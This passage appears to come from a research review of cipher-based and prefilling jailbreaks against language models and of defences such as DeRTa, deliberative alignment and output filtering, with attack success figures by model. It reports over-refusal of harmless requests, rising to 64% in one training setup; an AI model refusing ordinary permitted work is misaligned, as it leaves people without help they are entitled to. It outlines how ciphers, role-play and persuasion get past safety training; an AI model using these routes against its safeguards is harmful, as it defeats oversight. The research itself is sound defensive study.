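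The main drawback was over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. That would make a model useless for many people with ordinary questions about sensitive subjects. After the researchers added 200 training examples to counter this, over-refusal fell to 18.0%, with an average attack success rate of 13.2%. This version is slightly less resistant to attacks but far more usable, and is the fairer one to judge the method by. The abstract's claim that DeRTa improves safety "without compromising performance" is hard to reconcile with the 64.0% figure unless performance excludes over-refusal.

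Later work suggests why the problem arose. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), safety training teaches models to associate refusal with harmless features of harmful requests as well as with the harm itself. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on bare refusals with training on explanations of why a request is harmful. After training on 256 bare refusals, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 48% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. After training on 2,048, it complied with 16%. With explanations alone, the figure stayed above 70% for training sets of up to 1,024 examples, and the model still rejected nearly all the harmful requests. DeRTa's refusal term rewards a bare "Sorry" many times in each example, so it may have had the same effect more strongly.

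OpenAI has since moved away from training that centres on refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI used refusal training for o3 but safe-completion training for GPT-5 Thinking. Safe-completion training is based on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the model should have refused the request, which leaves room for partial help. DeRTa also shifts the focus from the request to the answer, but the only safe behaviour it trains is stopping.

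### Tests by other researchers

Most independent tests of deeper refusal have used the method of Qi and colleagues, so their results apply to DeRTa only to the extent that the two methods are similar. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), for instance, discusses DeRTa in its review of earlier work, as a response to refusal position bias.

Experiments by Bach and colleagues support the basic idea. Qi's method cut the success rate of prefilling on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 23.0% to 0.8%. Against an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to the request, it cut the success rate from 51.0% to 1.6%, though the first figure varied enormously between runs.

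*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models with this kind of training refused less often as the harmful opening grew longer. At 500 tokens, five times the longest prefix in Qi and colleagues' training, they refused only about 40% of the time. DeRTa might hold up better because its refusal term covers the full length of each harmful answer, but a model may still have trouble with answers longer than any it trained on.

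Even without special treatment, some newer models resist the simplest form of prefilling. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) made Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct begin its responses with a short phrase of agreement, and the attack succeeded 6.74% of the time, or 1.86% after further safety training. The phrase contains nothing harmful, so this is an easier test for the model than the one Qi and colleagues used.

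Yuan and his co-authors did not test DeRTa on a real cipher such as Caesar or Morse, so their results don't establish that a model trained with it would be safe there. The 0.0% for SelfCipher comes from a prompt written entirely in plain language, so the model could recognize harmful text in its own answer as it had in training. With a real cipher, it would have to recognize the harm in enciphered text and stop answering.

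Some evidence suggests that training a model to refuse later in an answer does little to help it refuse unfamiliar kinds of request. *Mood Matters* (2026) studied harmful requests that differ only in grammar, such as a command and the same request phrased as a question. For Google's Gemma-2 9B, the largest difference in attack success between these forms was 25 percentage points before training with Qi and colleagues' method and 19 after. Changing a command to a question is a much smaller change than translating English into Morse code.

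## Comparisons across models: does capability make safety harder?

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* links unsafe behavior to capability. Yuan and colleagues ran their cipher experiments on both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. In English ASCII, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave unsafe answers to an average of 23.7% of items across the 11 domains, and GPT-4 to 72.1%. In Chinese Unicode, the averages were 17.4% and 45.2%. The researchers attributed the difference to GPT-4's better understanding of instructions and closer adherence to them, and they took the results as a warning about "increasingly large and powerful models".

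This argument combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that stronger models can read more kinds of input, which gives safety training more to cover. The second is that stronger models are less safe than weaker ones on input both can read. The third is that a stronger model may give more useful answers once someone gets past its safety training, which would make each failure more serious.

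### Reading a cipher and refusing in it

The paper gives strong evidence that GPT-4 could read more ciphers than GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced no valid replies in Morse, Caesar or Atbash, while GPT-4 could use all three at least some of the time. In ASCII, 48% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies were valid, compared with 100% of GPT-4's.

This makes it hard to compare how safe the two models were. The unsafety rate is calculated over all replies, including garbled ones, so a model that often fails to use the cipher looks safer than it is. Dividing the unsafety rate by the validity rate gives a rough estimate of how often a model was unsafe when its reply made sense. The table shows this estimate for the crimes items, in the settings that both models could use.

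| Setting | GPT-3.5-Turbo: unsafe / valid | Corrected | GPT-4: unsafe / valid | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII (English) | 37.2% / 48% | 78% | 68.3% / 100% | 68% |
| UTF (Chinese) | 39.2% / 52% | 75% | 46.2% / 98% | 47% |
| Unicode (Chinese) | 26.6% / 72% | 37% | 10.7% / 98% | 11% |
| SelfCipher (English) | 38.2% / 100% | 38% | 70.9% / 96% | 74% |
| SelfCipher (Chinese) | 35.7% / 100% | 36% | 53.3% / 100% | 53% |

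In ASCII and UTF, GPT-4's higher unsafety rate disappears after the correction, so comprehension is enough to explain it. In Unicode, GPT-4 was the safer model even before the correction.

The division is only rough, because each validity rate comes from 50 replies. With 24 valid replies out of 50, GPT-3.5-Turbo's true validity rate in ASCII could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 62%, which would put the corrected figure between 60% and 100%. The AI judge was also much less reliable on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ASCII replies, agreeing with human annotators on 79.2% of them, compared with 98.0% of GPT-4's. The crimes results therefore give no good reason to think GPT-4 was less safe than GPT-3.5-Turbo in ASCII, though they don't show the reverse either.

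The averages across all domains are less clear. If GPT-3.5-Turbo's validity rate were 48% in every domain, its corrected average in ASCII would be about 49%, still well below GPT-4's 72.1%. But the researchers measured validity only on the crimes items, and in many of the other domains unsafe answers were rude or discouraging ones.

SelfCipher provides the best evidence that GPT-4 was less safe on input both models could read, because its text is all in plain language and nearly all the replies were valid. On the 199 English crimes items, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 76 unsafe answers and GPT-4 gave 141. Chance or differences in comprehension can't explain a gap that large.

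The experiments with altered prompts suggest why. When the researchers replaced the unsafe demonstrations with harmless ones, GPT-4 was safer than GPT-3.5-Turbo in all five settings in the table. In ASCII, the unsafety rates were 2.0% for GPT-4 and 22.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and in UTF they were 1.5% and 43.7%. This fits the researchers' explanation that GPT-4 followed the prompt more closely. It followed harmless examples as well as unsafe ones, so its ability made it less safe mainly when the prompt showed it how to misbehave. In Wei and colleagues' terms, this looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalization.

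### Other models of 2023

Yuan and colleagues also tried six other models on the English crimes items. Of these, only Anthropic's Claude 2 could use ASCII. Its validity rate was 96%, and none of its answers were unsafe. The sample was apparently about 50 items, so its true unsafe rate could have been as high as about 6%, still far below GPT-4's 68.3%. This shows that a model could read an encoding well and remain safe in it, even with unsafe demonstrations in the prompt. Claude 2 could not use Caesar, so the experiment did not test its safety in that cipher.

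With SelfCipher, the models' unsafety rates did not follow their ability to read ciphers. Falcon-Chat, an open model with 180 billion parameters, could use neither ASCII nor Caesar, yet it gave unsafe answers to 70% of the items, about the same as GPT-4. The rate was 6% for Claude 2 and 2% for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, it was 16% for the smallest, 24% for the middle one and 0% for the largest, although the researchers suspected that a safety prompt in the online demo had protected that one. How developers trained these models or set them up probably mattered more than how capable the models were.

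### Later versions and larger models

Yuan and his co-authors tested SelfCipher again in the DeRTa paper, using 2024 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The models' earlier order reversed, with GPT-4 giving harmful answers to 6.5% of the requests and GPT-3.5-Turbo to 81.0%. Because the new test used 200 requests from other benchmarks, five demonstrations instead of three, and human judges, its figures are not directly comparable with those from 2023. But GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was much higher than in 2023, so an easier test is unlikely to explain GPT-4's low rate.

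OpenAI had probably improved GPT-4's safety training in the meantime, and may have trained it against this attack, which was already public. The improvement did not cover every unusual format. Under CodeAttack, which presents a harmful request as a programming task, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 82.5% of requests and GPT-3.5-Turbo to 85.0%.

Comparisons between commercial models mix the effects of capability with those of training. A cleaner test is to give two sizes of the same model the same safety data. Yuan and his co-authors did this with standard safety training and a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. SelfCipher attacks then succeeded 31.0% of the time against LLaMA3 with 8 billion parameters and 51.5% of the time against the version with 70 billion. They succeeded about 91% of the time against each of the two Mistral models. Training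 all the weights of the smaller LLaMA3 instead of using LoRA lowered its rate to 12.0%. DeRTa, again with LoRA, cut the smaller model's rate to 0.5%. The larger model's rate with DeRTa was slightly lower, so it was no harder to protect against this attack.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, found a larger difference. After they trained two sizes of LLaMA-3.1 to refuse harmful requests directly, SelfCipher succeeded on 58.0% of requests with the 8-billion-parameter model and 94.5% with the 70-billion-parameter model. They used LoRA only for the larger model, which may account for some of the gap. Popular role-play prompts also succeeded more often on the larger model (70.0%, compared with 45.5% on the smaller), but rephrasing requests in the past tense (40.0% vs. 50.0%) and persuasion (72.0% vs. 92.0%) succeeded less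 often.

These results suggest that the effect of size depends on the attack. SelfCipher and role-play prompts tell a model how to behave, and a larger model may follow those instructions more faithfully. Rephrasing and persuasion disguise the request, but a larger model may be better at recognizing what the user wants. This is a hypothesis, since the results cover only two sizes and two training methods, but it would explain why no single trend covers all jailbreaks.

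### Using capability to improve safety

In December 2024, OpenAI argued that gains in capability could make models safer, as when o1 decoded the ROT13 request and refused it. Its method, deliberative alignment, responds to two weaknesses in ordinary safety training. A model has to answer without time to think through a difficult request, and it has to infer the rules from examples because it is never shown the rules themselves.

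OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then put the relevant safety rules in the prompt and collected answers in which the model reasoned about them. Before training on these answers, it removed the rules from the prompts, so the model had to learn to recall them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, another model with access to the rules scored the answers. The o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

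In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, presented at the ICML conference, Wang and colleagues argue that models already have much of the safety knowledge they need. They sampled many answers to each request, instead of one, to see whether the model could produce a safe one. SelfCipher's success rate fell from 58.0% to 16.5% against the smaller model with 64 answers per request, and from 94.5% to 35.0% against the larger model with 128. They concluded that refusal training does not reliably draw on this knowledge.

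"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for this, because a model that refused at random in only 5% of its answers would have a 96% chance of refusing at least once in 64 attempts. Their training experiment is more persuasive. They had GPT-4o write step-by-step reasoning about harmful requests, following a set of guidelines, and trained both models on it. SelfCipher then failed completely against both. Persuasion still worked on 44.0% of requests with the smaller model and 38.0% with the larger, so this training did not protect the models equally against all attacks.

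SelfCipher requires no decoding, so these results do not show what happens with encoded text. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested this more directly in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, which asked five models from 2024 to decode harmless and harmful text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best decoder, but it also withheld the most when the text was harmful. In Caesar, it recovered 99% of the harmless texts exactly but only 64% of the harmful instructions, compared with 90% and 76% for GPT-4o. In Morse, Claude recovered 95% and 61%, while GPT-4o recovered 86% of both.

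At least in this comparison, better decoding was associated with more caution. But decoding a harmful instruction is not the same as carrying it out, and Maskey and colleagues regard a refusal to decode as a failure to do the task. Some of the missed texts were also errors rather than refusals. In Atbash, Claude recovered far fewer harmful instructions exactly, but a measure of partial overlap fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, which suggests small errors more than refusals.

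They also tested Llama Guard, a separate safety filter from Meta, with GPT-4o. When the filter checked only the encoded input, GPT-4o still decoded 73% of the harmful instructions in Caesar cipher. Checking the decoded output reduced this to 7%, with almost no effect on harmless text. This supports Wei and colleagues' argument that a safeguard must be able to understand what it is checking. The filter would have the same difficulty with the output if the model replied in cipher.

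It is less certain that reasoning improves models' decisions about safety. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether each model would eventually refuse, using its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, where chance is 50%. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and none of the models became both safer on harmful requests and more willing to answer harmless ones.

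These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the experiments did not involve ciphers. Encoded requests may be a special case, because a model can hardly judge a request before decoding it, and reasoning gives it room to decode. The frontier models that Rivasseau successfully attacked with ciphers were answering without reasoning first.

Better reasoning can also make models less safe. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training on harmless reasoning tasks made models more compliant with harmful requests, in part because they played down the harm in their reasoning. A small amount of training in safety reasoning counteracted this without reducing the models' reasoning ability. Developers therefore cannot count on better reasoning to improve safety unless they also train the model to reason about safety.

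OpenAI has since tried to train good behaviour that carries over to new situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and concern for human welfare. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one trained with the same computing power but without this data. It was also less likely to behave harmfully when prompts assigned it a harmful persona. This is encouraging evidence that safety training can generalize, but a persona described in ordinary language is much closer to what models see in training than a request in cipher.

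### What a model can still do after a jailbreak

Yuan and colleagues' results on everyday tasks gave an early sign that stronger models would be more useful to someone who got past their safety training. In ASCII, GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded on 37% of the tasks and GPT-4 on 98%. A weaker model might agree to a harmful request in cipher and still give an answer too garbled or inaccurate to use.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, examined this at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. They applied each to questions from five biology benchmarks and measured how much accuracy the model lost. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, lost 33.1% of its normal performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%.

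The study used harmless questions, so it measured how well the models performed under a jailbreak, not how often they refused. The researchers assumed the results would carry over to harmful questions. They tested only Anthropic's models. They also reported the best result from ten ways of asking each question, and an attacker who couldn't check the answers might not do as well. Most of the jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters. Performance may drop more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, the average performance loss was 40%.

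Even so, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks making a frontier model much less capable when arguing that it is safe to release. If they are right, capability makes safety harder even if a stronger model refuses harmful requests as often as a weaker one, because its failures would be more dangerous. Its developer would therefore need a lower failure rate to keep the risk the same.

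### How later researchers have used the paper

These later studies mostly use the cipher paper as a source of tests and examples and do not take up its broad claim about powerful models. Zhu and colleagues credit three of their 28 jailbreaks to it, including those based on Morse and ASCII. Wang and colleagues use SelfCipher to check whether safety training extends to attacks it did not cover. Maskey and colleagues cite the paper for the idea that models understand only ciphers common in their training data, and their own results were consistent with this. All five models they tested failed almost completely on the Bacon cipher, which is simple but rare.

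SelfCipher has become a less informative test because some models now resist it completely. When Yuan and his co-authors tried it on LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, Meta's own safety-trained version of the model, it never succeeded, while CodeAttack succeeded on 80.5% of the same 200 requests.
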